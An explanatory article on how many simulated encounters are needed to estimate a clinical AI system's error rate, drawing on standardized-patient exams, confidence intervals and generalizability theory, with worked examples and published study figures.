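# How many simulated encounters it takes to estimate a clinical AI system's error rate

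## Cases, encounters and error rates

Developers, hospitals and purchasers often test a clinical AI system on simulated encounters before patients depend on it. In a simulated encounter, the patient is replaced by a trained actor, a recording of two people playing doctor and patient, or a second AI system. The testers count the system's errors and use the count to estimate how often it will err in practice. Sometimes the count comes from very few encounters. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province's purchasing agency judged the accuracy of competing AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, on the same two simulated recordings.

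The number of encounters a test needs depends on what the testers want to claim. One encounter is enough to show that a system can tell a patient with a heart attack to wait until Monday. To claim with 95% confidence that the system makes this error in fewer than one encounter in a hundred, the testers need about 300 encounters without that error, each with a different patient. Medical schools have worked on the same problem since the 1960s, because they too must judge from a few staged consultations how a student will treat new patients.

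### Standardized patients and the OSCE

Barrows and Abrahamson introduced the simulated patient in 1964 as a way to teach clinical skills. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) distinguishes two terms that people often swap. A simulated patient is a person, usually a layperson, who plays someone with a given condition and may improvise around a short brief. A standardized patient follows a detailed script so that every examinee gets the same performance, whoever plays the part. American schools tend to say "standardized" for both. This consistency between performances makes measurement possible. If the patient became more forthcoming between the ninth student and the tenth, nobody could tell whether the tenth took a better history or had an easier time.

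Standardized patients do much of their work in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Older exams used real patients. In a "long case", a student spent 30 to 45 minutes with one patient, often unobserved, and then answered unstructured questions from the examiners. The next student might get a harder patient. *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013) describes candidates moving around a circuit of short timed stations, where a trained examiner at each station marks every candidate on the same task with the same scoring sheet. The original design had 18 stations of four and a half minutes, plus two rest stations. That guide dates the first OSCE to Dundee in 1972. Gleeson (2026), who helped design the exam and coined its name, dates it to June 1977 in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, and describes more than 100 final-year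 students going through 20 stations in a morning.

PLAB 2, a British licensing exam for doctors who qualified abroad, has 16 scenarios of eight minutes each, according to the General Medical Council's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?* A typical one, in the Council's *A sample OSCE station*, is a telephone consultation with a 45-year-old man who has a pain in his head. The candidate has to find out the rest from a role player. Some exams have fewer, longer encounters, and Ferrell (1995), in *Clinical performance assessment using standardized patients*, points out that these measure different skills from the short stations. In either format, one case is not enough, because performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another. Medical educators call this case specificity.

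### Staged encounters for AI systems

People who test AI systems have adopted these formats, sometimes openly. For example, *MedPI* (2026), a benchmark for AI that talks to patients, counts standardized patients and structured scoring as part of the gold standard.

An AI scribe only has to listen, so testers can record a role-play and play the same recording to every product. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had ten pharmacists act out 110 medication histories in pairs, one as the patient and the other wearing camera glasses. They used ten recordings to develop their scribe and kept 100 for the test. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a narrower study. Three medical students acted out five scripts containing 20 deliberate interpreter's mistakes, and the investigators checked which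 mistakes appeared in the notes of two scribes.

Testing a system that talks to patients requires someone to play the patient. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, in an OSCE over video calls. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios, with AMIE or a primary care physician as the clinician. Twenty other physicians evaluated the consultations, in part with a 20-point scoring sheet specific to each scenario.

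Cleland and colleagues name the cost of actors as perhaps the main disadvantage of simulated patients, and language models can play the patient more cheaply. In *IMCBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical conversations that include a photograph, the model playing the patient receives a scenario, a health record, an opening question and a personality. It talks to the AI assistant for up to 35 patient turns, stopping earlier if it judges that the two have exchanged everything relevant. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) splits patient simulation into two technical problems: building a clinically valid patient, and getting a model to express that patient throughout a conversation. A model can fail at either. Nagda and colleagues used AI-played patients and an automatic grader while developing AMIE, then used the actors for the study itself.

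### What there is to count

Suppose a hospital wants to test an AI system that takes a history from people with chest pain and advises them how urgently to seek care. The testers write 20 cases, eight of which are emergencies. In one emergency, a 58-year-old smoker has had heavy pressure in his chest for an hour and feels sick, and the right advice is to call an ambulance. In one of the other 12 cases, a 24-year-old has a sharp pain whenever she presses on a spot she strained at the gym, and she can stay at home. An actor plays each case once. Two cardiologists read every transcript and mark ten decisions in it, such as whether the system asked when the pain began and how urgent it judged the problem to be.

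| Unit | Meaning | In the chest-pain test |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One scripted patient problem, with its history, findings and correct handling | 20 |
| Run | One encounter of the system with a given case | 1 per case |
| Encounter | One complete interaction between the system and a patient | 20 |
| Scored decision | One item within an encounter that a grader marks right or wrong | 200 |
| Grader | The person or AI model that decides whether an encounter contained an error | 2 |

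The cardiologists produce 400 marks, but the test still has only 20 patient problems. Repeat runs can also raise the count without adding problems. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the smoker might get an ambulance in one run and an appointment in the next, and running his case five times is a good way to find that out. But five runs of each case make 100 encounters with the same 20 problems, and the hospital learns very little from the extra 80 about how the system would handle a new problem.

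Published tests have the same layers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from written questions that physicians had sent to specialists. It has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 core cases and 1,000 altered versions of them. It also has 12,747 expert annotations of 4,249 possible actions.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports how OpenAI's consumer health tool responded to 960 written prompts. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 responses about two scenarios. The advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 128 further responses about four classic emergencies, including the sudden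 chest pain of a torn aorta, the tool never under-triaged. The 52% therefore depended heavily on which two emergencies were included, even though it was based on 64 responses.

### Which errors, and out of what

An error rate is the share of a specified population of encounters in which the system makes a specified kind of error. People often specify only the population or only the kind of error.

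Suppose the chest-pain system missed two emergencies, sent five of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily, and failed to ask a question it should have asked nine times. It then made 16 wrong decisions out of 200, an error rate of 8%. It missed an emergency in 10% of the 20 encounters, but in 25% of the eight encounters that involved an emergency. If 11 of the 20 encounters contained at least one mistake, 55% is also a correct error rate.

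The spread is just as wide in real tests. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 480 responses could be scored against a single right answer. The tool under-triaged 9% of them and over-triaged 25%. Of the 64 that concerned the heart, it under-triaged none and over-triaged 34%. That result is perfect for someone who cares only about missed heart problems, but the over-triage would matter to someone running a crowded emergency department.

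Omissions are easier to overlook than incorrect entries. Menz and colleagues ran their 100 recordings through the scribe twice, once with video and once with sound alone, and checked 2,160 entries each time. They found 36 incorrect entries with video and 52 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found 10 missing entries with video and 358 without. A tester who counted only incorrect entries would have concluded that the two versions were about equally accurate. *Beyond human ears* notes that published hallucination rates for AI scribes are hard to compare because some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

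The error rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate how much harm each action, or its omission, could cause. Depending on the model, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing at all would have carried that potential in 37% of cases. Counting mild errors as well could only have raised the models' rates.

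The error rate also depends on whether the unit is the encounter or the single decision. With video, the pharmacists' scribe got 46 of 2,160 entries wrong, or 2%. Each recording had about 22 entries. If the errors fell at random, roughly 37 of the 100 medication histories would contain at least one. Far fewer would if the errors clustered in a few recordings. A clinician who has to check and sign each history probably cares more about how many histories contain an error than about the 2%.

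### Two errors in 20 encounters

The system missed two emergencies in 20 encounters. If we assume for now that the 20 cases were drawn at random from the target population, meaning all the encounters to which the hospital wants the result to apply, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%. Another 20 cases might well have given a different count, and this chance variation is called sampling error. If the true rate were exactly 10%, about 12% of tests of this size would find no errors, 27% would find one, 29% two, 19% three, and 13% four or more.

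Variance measures how widely results scatter around their average. A single encounter either contains an error or does not, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the true error rate. With p = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The error rate measured over n independent encounters has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which for 20 encounters is 0.09/20 = 0.0045. The square root of that is the standard error, 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. This is roughly the typical distance between the error rate measured over 20 encounters and the true rate.

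A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result. A common shortcut is to go about two standard errors either way, which gives −3% to 23%. An error rate can't be negative, and the shortcut tends to fail like this when there are so few errors. An exact calculation, from the probability of each possible count, gives 1.2% to 31.7%. The "95%" describes the method. If the hospital repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A hospital worried about safety will look mostly at the top end. The one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, is 28%. After this test, the system could still be missing an emergency in one encounter out of fifty or one out of four.

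Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, the hospital needs four times as many encounters to halve it. The margin of error also depends on what is counted as n. Menz and colleagues planned for at least 300 entries of each type and an expected accuracy of 95%, which gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points either way. Using the 100 recordings as n gives 4.3 points. The true margin is probably between the two, because entries from one recording share a speaker and a room and so are not independent. Accuracy on patient details ranged from 80% to 100% depending on which pharmacist took part.

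### Precision and bias

A bigger test is more precise because it has less sampling error, but it is just as biased. Bias is the difference between the true error rate and the average rate the test would give over endless repetitions.

AI-played patients are a likely source of bias in the estimated error rate. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) compared what language models wrote when playing patients with what real patients had said. The models' patients were polite, structured and medically coherent, and lacked real patients' changing moods and odd turns of phrase. For example, a simulated patient with chest pain would report the pressure, when it began and the ache in the left arm, in that order, while a real patient may insist that it is indigestion and ask which antacid to buy.

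Suppose the system errs in 10% of encounters with the polite patients and in 15% with real ones. After 2,000 polite encounters with the expected 200 errors, the hospital would have a confidence interval of about 9% to 11%, which excludes the 15% error rate with real patients. The interval from 20 encounters included 15%, but only because it was so wide.

Bias can also come from the setting, the cases or the graders, and it can make the estimated error rate too high or too low. Menz and colleagues recorded in quiet rooms, with freshly printed labels and medicine packages always present, conditions that probably reduced their scribe's errors. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, every model did worse when physicians changed details of a case that had no bearing on the right answer, so testing only the 100 original cases would have overstated how reliable the models were. A hospital that filled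 its test with unusually hard emergencies would get too high a rate. To reduce any of these biases, testers have to change the patients, the cases or the graders, or measure the bias and correct for it.

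## How generalizability theory separates the sources of error in a score

The standard error of 6.7 percentage points in the chest-pain test combines several sources of error. Different cases, a stricter cardiologist or different wording by the system could each have changed the count, but the standard error doesn't show how much each contributes. A hospital needs to know this to plan its next test. If the cases cause most of the error, it should write more cases rather than pay for a third cardiologist.

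Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to separate the sources of error in a score, and set it out in full in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls the book the definitive treatment but too difficult for most beginners. Shavelson and Webb's 1991 primer and Brennan's 2001 textbook are easier introductions. The theory was developed around tests of people, where many examinees get scores and the tester needs to distinguish strong examinees from weak ones.

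### One score in four parts

Take an invented exam in which 50 medical students each see the same ten cases, and an examiner marks every encounter out of 100. The simplest model adds up four parts:

score = overall mean + examinee effect + case effect + residual

The overall mean, across all students and all the cases the school might have set, is 65. One student would average 68 across all those cases, so her examinee effect is +3. One of the cases is a woman whose breathlessness comes from a blood clot in the lung. Students average 61 on it, so its case effect is −4. The model adds both effects to the overall mean and predicts a score of 64 for this student on this case. She scores 74, so the residual is 10 points.

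The 68 is her universe score. *Medical education assessment* (Tavakol and Brennan, 2013) defines it as her average over all similarly built forms of the test. Nobody ever observes this average, so we estimate it from ten cases.

The residual mixes two things, as Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, explain. One is the interaction between examinee and case: the student spent last month on a chest ward, saw two patients with clots, and thought of a clot at once. Another student would have gained his 10 points on the abdominal pain. The other is plain chance, such as an actor who mentioned her long flight without being asked. Each student meets each case only once, so the exam can't separate the two. That would take a second attempt at the same case by a student who had forgotten the first. (An AI system that keeps no memory between conversations can oblige.)

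Each effect's variance component measures how much that effect varies from student to student or from case to case. In the invented exam, the components are 10 for students, 15 for cases and 75 for the residual, so only a tenth of the variance in single marks comes from differences in students' general ability. Case specificity shows up as a large residual like this one.

### Estimating the components and predicting another test

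Testers first run a generalizability study, in which they collect scores and estimate the variance components. In a decision study, they then use those components to predict, without testing new examinees, how precise a test of a different size would be.

The estimates come from analysis of variance. In the invented exam, the testers average each student's ten marks, take the variance of those 50 averages, and multiply it by ten. This gives the mean square for examinees, 175. If the students were all equally good, the residual would still make their averages vary, and the mean square would be about 75. Dividing the excess of 100 by the ten cases gives the examinee component, 10. The mean square for cases is 825, so the case component is (825 − 75)/50 = 15.

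To predict a test with n cases, the testers divide by n every component that involves cases. Which components count as error depends on what the score is for. If the school wants to rank the students, a hard set of cases does no harm, because it lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Only the residual can change the order. With p for person (the examinee), c for case and e for chance error:

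relative error variance = σ²(pc,e)/n

If the school wants to know whether a student reaches a fixed standard, a hard set of cases can fail someone who deserves to pass, and the case component has to go in as well:

absolute error variance = [σ²(c) + σ²(pc,e)]/n

Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, gives the written driving test as an example of an absolute decision, because a candidate passes or fails on the number of wrong answers, regardless of how other candidates do. Absolute error also matters for a ranking when the examinees don't all get the same questions. Bloch and Norman give the example of a school that writes new questions for the second day of an exam so that the first day's students can't share the answers.

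Ten cases give a relative error variance of 7.5 and an absolute error variance of 9. The absolute standard error is the square root of 9, or 3, so a student who averages 65 over the ten cases has a 95% interval of about 59 to 71. If the students' universe scores follow a bell curve, more than nine in ten of them also fall in that range. For this class, then, the test can do little more than identify a few students at the extremes.

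Two coefficients express the same thing on a scale from 0 to 1. Each divides the variance that comes from real differences between examinees by that variance plus error:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(p)/[σ²(p) + relative error variance] = 10/17.5 = 0.57

dependability coefficient = σ²(p)/[σ²(p) + absolute error variance] = 10/19 = 0.53

The generalizability coefficient is also roughly the expected correlation between the students' scores on this test and their scores on a second test with ten new cases. Bloch and Norman want a coefficient well over 0.8 for a high-stakes exam, and describe 0.6 to 0.7 as typical of tests that only guide learning.

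| Cases in the invented exam | Relative error variance | Absolute error variance | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 45 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 36 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The school needs 30 cases to reach a coefficient of 0.80 for ranking and 36 for absolute level. The first ten extra cases raise the generalizability coefficient by 0.16, but the next ten raise it by only 0.07.

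When Ontario bought AI scribes, the purchasing agency played the same two recordings to every product, so none was disadvantaged by getting harder recordings. But a scribe that happened to cope well with those voices could still have finished ahead of a better one. If scribes varied as these invented students do, a ranking from two recordings would have a coefficient of 0.21, as in the row for two cases.

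### Adding graders

The examiner is another possible source of error. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) analysed a final exam taken by 278 students in Mexico City. Each station had only one examiner, so the analysis could not separate the effects of station, patient and examiner. A low average at a station might mean that the case was difficult or that the examiner marked strictly.

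Looking at one source of error at a time can also make scores seem more reliable than they are. Shavelson invented data for five soldiers who load, unjam and unload a revolver while four judges time them on two occasions. The soldiers who are fast at one task are fast at the others, so the older kind of reliability coefficient, calculated across tasks, is 0.99. But the judges disagree about which soldiers are fast, and the soldiers' ranking changes between occasions. With Shavelson's variance components, the generalizability coefficient for one judge timing one task on one occasion is 0.41.

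In generalizability theory, sources of variation in the measurement, such as tasks, judges and occasions, are called facets. Bloch and Norman describe how an OSCE could study graders as a facet by filming every encounter and having the same two raters watch all of them. Every grader then marks every case, so cases and graders are crossed. The model grows from three components to seven. It keeps the components for examinees, cases and the examinee-by-case interaction, and adds three for graders. Graders may differ in overall strictness (g), be harsh about one case (cg), or be generous to one student because they like that student's brisk manner (pg). The seventh component is the residual, which combines chance with effects specific to one examinee, case and grader together.

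Brennan works through a crossed design with an invented writing test, in which essay questions take the place of cases. His components are 0.25 for persons, 0.06 for questions, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for persons by questions, 0.04 for persons by raters, zero for questions by raters and 0.12 for the residual. Each component shrinks by the number of questions, the number of raters, or both. With three questions and two raters:

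relative error variance = 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Adding the question and rater components raises the error variance to 0.12 and gives a dependability coefficient of 0.68.

The school can now compare different numbers of questions and raters. Six questions with two raters and three questions with four raters both give 12 marks per person, but the coefficient is 0.82 for the first design and 0.78 for the second, because questions cause more of the error than raters do. If the same two raters mark everything, their tendency to be harsher or more lenient toward particular people adds 0.02 to the error variance however many essays those people write, so the coefficient can never rise above 0.93.

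Using different raters for each question, which nests raters in questions, avoids this. Three questions with two raters each bring in six raters instead of two, and Brennan's coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.76 with the same number of marks. But a nested design can't separate a strict rater from a hard question. Shavelson therefore repeats Cronbach's advice to cross everything in the generalizability study, where the aim is to find the sources of error. Afterwards, Shavelson sees nesting as an advantage because it samples more of whatever causes the error. In the chest-pain test, both cardiologists read every transcript, so the design is crossed. If each had read a different ten, nobody could have told a strict cardiologist from a hard batch of cases.

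### Random and fixed facets

All these calculations treat the cases as a sample from a larger collection, which makes cases a random facet. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* contrasts this with a fixed facet, where the testers are interested only in the items on the test. Bloch and Norman imagine an exam that always uses the ten most common clinical situations. Passing it shows that students can handle those ten situations, but does not show that they are competent in general.

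Fixing a facet raises the coefficient. In Brennan's writing test, a second investigator takes the same data but intends to use the same three questions every time. A person's knack for those questions is now part of what he wants to measure, so the 0.05 of variance it contributes moves from error to real differences between persons. The coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88, with no additional essays, but he can no longer draw conclusions about how people would do on other questions. If he fixed the raters as well, there would be no error left, which Brennan calls nonsensical.

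A vendor who reports how consistently a system handles the vendor's own 20 cases has fixed the cases in this sense. A hospital can't treat those cases as fixed, because its patients will bring other problems. It could reasonably fix the division into emergencies and other complaints, though, and sample the cases in each group. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) did this with a writing exam in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. They fixed two types of task, stories and emails, because every version of the exam would contain both, and treated the tasks within each type as random.

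Strictly, a random facet requires random sampling, but hardly anyone does it. Shavelson admits that the armed services did not choose their tasks or judges at random, and often did not choose their soldiers at random either. The usual defence is exchangeability, which means that the testers would have accepted other cases of the same kind just as readily. No formula can check this, because it is a judgment about how they chose the cases. It fails if they picked the cases that were easiest to script.

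A facet can also become fixed unintentionally. If one actor plays every patient, the actor's manner never varies, so researchers can't count it as error. The coefficient then describes performance only with that actor.

### The same test in a more uniform class

A test's reliability depends as much on who takes it as on the cases. Suppose the school gives the same ten cases to a class whose universe scores spread half as widely. The examinee component falls to a quarter of its size, from 10 to 2.5. The cases, examiners and error variances have not changed, so each student's score is as precise as before. But the generalizability coefficient falls from 0.57 to 2.5/(2.5 + 7.5) = 0.25, and reaching 0.80 would now take 120 cases instead of 30. In a mixed group of beginners and experienced doctors, with an examinee component of 40, the coefficient for the same ten cases would be 0.84.

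Bloch and Norman give an extreme example of this, in which every student gets nine out of ten, so agreement is perfect but reliability is zero. A reliability coefficient from another exam is therefore no guide to how many cases a new test needs, unless the new examinees differ from one another about as much as the old ones did. The other exam's error variances are a better guide, provided the new cases and marking are similar.

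A reliability coefficient can't be calculated when only one thing is being measured. Bloch and Norman give the example of a hospital that asks patients to rate its only inpatient ward and hopes to find out how reliable the ratings are. It can't, because there is no variance between wards. A hospital testing a single AI system has the same problem. It can still estimate the absolute error, which is how far the average on the tested cases may lie from the average over all the cases they represent, and that is what it needs for an error rate.

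### Shaky components and pass/fail scores

The components are estimates, and often poor ones, although the formulas treat them as known. Shavelson repeats a warning from Cronbach and colleagues that components estimated from a couple of occasions or observers are unstable. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the problem with artificial data in which three language models rate 120 pieces of writing. The component for differences in severity between the models was estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval is this wide because three graders give very little information about graders in general, however many ratings they make. The residual, which rested on 7,200 ratings, was estimated at 0.108, with an interval from 0.104 to 0.112.

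An estimated variance component can even be negative. If the mean square for examinees in the invented exam had been 60 instead of 175, the examinee component would have been (60 − 75)/10, or −1.5. A variance can't be negative, so the usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero. Errors that leave the estimate positive are harder to notice, but they still change how many cases the school plans to use. If the true examinee component is 5 but the estimate is 10, the school will use 30 cases when it needs 60 for a coefficient of 0.80.

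The theory also assumes that examinees stay the same throughout. But students learn between one day of an exam and the next, and Shavelson concedes that the method has limited power to tell real change from random fluctuation.

Pass/fail scores cause a different problem because the model adds effects together. If a student passes 95% of cases and a particular case is 10 points easier than average, the model predicts that the student will pass it 105% of the time. Shavelson considers analysis of variance inaccurate for such data, and cites a 1983 study by Muthén in which it tended to overestimate the error components and underestimate reliability. Bloch and Norman disagree, and have analysed pass/fail scores this way themselves. They argue that averages over more than about ten observations follow a bell curve however the single scores are distributed, and that the basic reliability coefficient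 is mathematically identical to kappa, a standard measure of agreement on yes/no judgments.

Their argument is reasonable for ranking students who pass about half their cases, but much weaker for rare errors. The variance per case is 0.25 for a student who errs in half of all cases and about 0.02 for one who errs in 2%. The model gives both the same residual variance, so it makes the first student's error rate look more certain than it is and the second's look less certain. Error counts from ten-case tests also don't form anything like a bell curve at a 2% error rate, since 82% of such tests would find no errors. For a clinical AI system that rarely makes the error in question, it is safer to calculate from the probability of each possible error count, as in the exact interval for two errors in 20 encounters.

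## How many cases examinations of clinicians have needed

The invented exam needed 30 cases to rank students with a generalizability coefficient of 0.80. Some real exams have reached that level with eight long cases, while others would have needed more than 40 short ones. Exams need so many cases mainly because of case specificity, which researchers found in the 1970s while looking for a general skill of clinical reasoning.

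*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students work with standardized patients. At Michigan State the participants thought aloud during the encounter, while at McMaster they watched a videotape of it afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. Students and experts reasoned in much the same way, though the experts' first guesses at a diagnosis were better. Both had several possible diagnoses in mind within a few minutes, and then gathered information to confirm or exclude them.

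Doing well with one patient only weakly predicted doing well with the next, which is evidence against a general skill. Scores on two different problems typically had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, who published the Michigan State work in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), called this content specificity. If the correlation is 0.2 and the scores follow a bell curve, a student in the top half of the class on the first case has a 56% chance of being in the top half on the second, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

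The typical correlation between two cases is also the reliability of a test with only one case. To predict the reliability of a longer test, exam designers use a formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

This gives the same answer as dividing the residual variance by the number of cases, if cases are the only facet. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 takes 10 cases when the correlation between cases is 0.3, 16 when it is 0.2, and 36 when it is 0.1.

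Large exams with standardized patients had the same problem. *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) reported coefficients between 0.41 and 0.85, most of them around 0.50 to 0.60. Performance varied from case to case, even within one specialty or when two patients had the same diagnosis but different complaints. So one patient with chest pain isn't enough to test a clinician on heart attacks.

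Van der Vleuten and Swanson reviewed the earlier exams in *Assessment of Clinical Skills with Standardized Patients* (1990). Vu and Barrows report that van der Vleuten and Swanson advised schools with few examiners to add cases and put fewer examiners on each one. They also recommended interpreting scores in terms of mastery, meaning whether each examinee has reached a standard. Swanson and van der Vleuten (2013) published an update under the same title.

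### Reliability by hours of testing

*Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) has the most convenient figures for planning, because it lists the reliability of several kinds of exam after one, two, four and eight hours. Its OSCE figures come from one 1988 study of a skills test in Maastricht. The table compares these OSCE figures with what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the one-hour figure, and converts the hours into stations.

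| Testing time | Reported OSCE reliability | Spearman–Brown prediction | Five-minute stations | Ten-minute stations | Fifteen-minute stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 0.54 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 0.69 | 0.70 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 0.82 | 0.82 | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 96 | 48 | 32 |

The reported figures match the formula to within 0.01. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 3.4 hours of testing, which is 21 ten-minute stations or 14 fifteen-minute stations. By the same formula, a single ten-minute station would have a reliability of 0.16, which is in the range of correlations that the researchers found in the 1970s.

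The conversion assumes that an hour of testing is worth the same however the school divides it, which seems roughly right. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* cites an exam for surgical residents that needed 38 stations of four and a half minutes, about three hours in all, to get above 0.80, and another design that reached that level with eight stations over four hours. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills*, from a veterinary school, gives the usual recommendation as 14 to 18 stations of 10 to 15 minutes, or between two hours 20 minutes and four and a half hours. Across these designs, the number of stations differs by a factor of almost five, but the testing time differs only by a factor of two.

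Peng, Luo and colleagues conclude in their meta-analysis, *Impact of station number and duration time per station on the reliability*, that five to ten stations of at most ten minutes each are likely to give good reliability. By the Maastricht figures, that many ten-minute stations would give a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.66. The gap may arise because a meta-analysis compares exams with different scoring sheets and different classes, some more mixed than others. This is a likelier explanation than the choice of coefficient, since Cronbach's alpha, the older reliability coefficient that Peng and colleagues used, equals the generalizability coefficient for ranking when calculated across stations. Projections from a single exam are a better guide to how much extra stations would improve reliability.

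Schools adopted the OSCE largely because it was standardized and objective. But in van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's figures, one hour of the old long-case exam has a reliability of 0.60, slightly better than the OSCE's 0.54. They argue that the OSCE improved on earlier exams mainly because students met more patients and more examiners, and much less because it was standardized. They acknowledge that the individual figures are weak evidence, because each kind of exam rests on one study and the designs differ. Some of the other rows also contain errors. For example, the multiple-choice row has 0.93 at both four and eight hours, when the formula gives 0.87 at four. But the argument fits the rest of the evidence, and it also applies to tests of AI systems, where a detailed script and a precise scoring sheet don't make up for having only a few cases.

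### Exams in Mexico, Korea and the West Indies

Anyone with an exam's variance components can check its reported reliability and calculate how many cases it needed. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues' exam in Mexico City had 18 six-minute stations, ten of them on history taking. Each student took one of four versions, which had different cases on similar topics. The variance component was 17.7 for students, 42.2 for stations and 187.4 for the residual. Most of the remaining variance came from differences in a station's difficulty between versions or between the six sites.

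They report a generalizability coefficient of 0.93, but their published variance components don't support it. Dividing the residual by the 18 stations gives a relative error variance of 10.4, and so a coefficient of 17.7/(17.7 + 10.4), or 0.63. This is within the range of 0.51 to 0.78 that they cite from earlier final exams. A school that trusted the 0.93 could conclude that six stations were enough for a coefficient of 0.80. By the published components, six stations would give 0.36, and reaching 0.80 would take 43 stations, or more than four hours of testing.

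In Korea, five medical schools cut their joint exam from 12 cases to eight because they lacked the resources for more. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, analysed the results of 439 students who took the eight-case exam over four days. Each case lasted 12 minutes and was scored on about 20 items. The generalizability coefficient was between 0.69 and 0.71, close to the target of 0.70. The coefficient for students' absolute level of performance was lower, at 0.56 to 0.59.

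Park and colleagues concluded that the schools could improve reliability by adding items to each case rather than adding cases, because the case component accounted for at most 2% of the variance, while the items and the residual accounted for more than 90%. But the case component reflects only differences in difficulty between cases. Case specificity appears in the interaction between student and case, which accounted for 2.60% of the variance on the first day, more than the 1.45% that came from differences between students.

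The interaction also shrinks more slowly than the residual as the test grows. There were 163 items that day but only eight cases, so the interaction added 2.60/8 = 0.33 to the relative error and the residual added 42.58/163 = 0.26. For a total of 240 items, Park and colleagues project a coefficient of 0.74 with eight cases of 30 items each and 0.77 with ten cases of 24 items each. Adding cases takes more staff than adding items, though. They estimated that two more cases would have required 32 more examiners and eight more standardized patients.

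We can estimate the effect of the cut from the first day's variance components. Twelve cases of the same length would have given a coefficient of about 0.79, compared with 0.71 for eight. Reaching 0.80 would take 13 cases for ranking the students and 26 for judging their absolute level.

The University of the West Indies has 17 stations in its final medical exam. In 2019, 260 students took the exam on its largest campus, and 3.9% failed. If the same students had been graded on only six of those stations, chosen at random, an average of 8.1% would have failed. With fewer stations, chance moves scores further from students' true levels, and when most students are above the pass mark, this moves more students below the mark than above it.

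On the same campus, scores on six stations had an average correlation of 0.84 with scores on all 17. This is weaker evidence for shortening the exam than it seems, because the six stations are part of the 17. If every mark were pure chance, with the same variance at each station, the correlation would still be √(6/17), or 0.59. The same problem arises when the developer of an AI benchmark shows that a short version agrees with the full one. A fair check would compare two sets of cases that don't overlap.

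### Standardized patients in real practice

Researchers also send standardized patients into ordinary clinics without telling the doctors which patient is the actor. In the studies that Vu and Barrows reviewed, doctors detected 2% to 4% of the actors. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth give these incognito visits a reliability of 0.61 after one hour and 0.76 after two. They list 0.82 for four hours and 0.86 for eight, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives those values for three and four hours. Either way, a reliable score for doctors in their own clinics also takes several hours of testing.

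Assessments may need fewer consultations with real patients than with standardized patients. In *Reliability of consultation skills assessments using standardised versus real patients*, Reinders, Blankenstein and colleagues (2011) had teachers rate the communication skills of 53 trainee general practitioners in 176 videotaped consultations. Reaching a reliability coefficient of 0.7 took two assessors and five consultations with real patients, or three assessors and 30 consultations with standardized patients. Real patients may not give a more accurate measurement, though, because trainees see the patients of their own practice. If one practice has easier patients than another, the analysis can count this as a consistent difference in skill.

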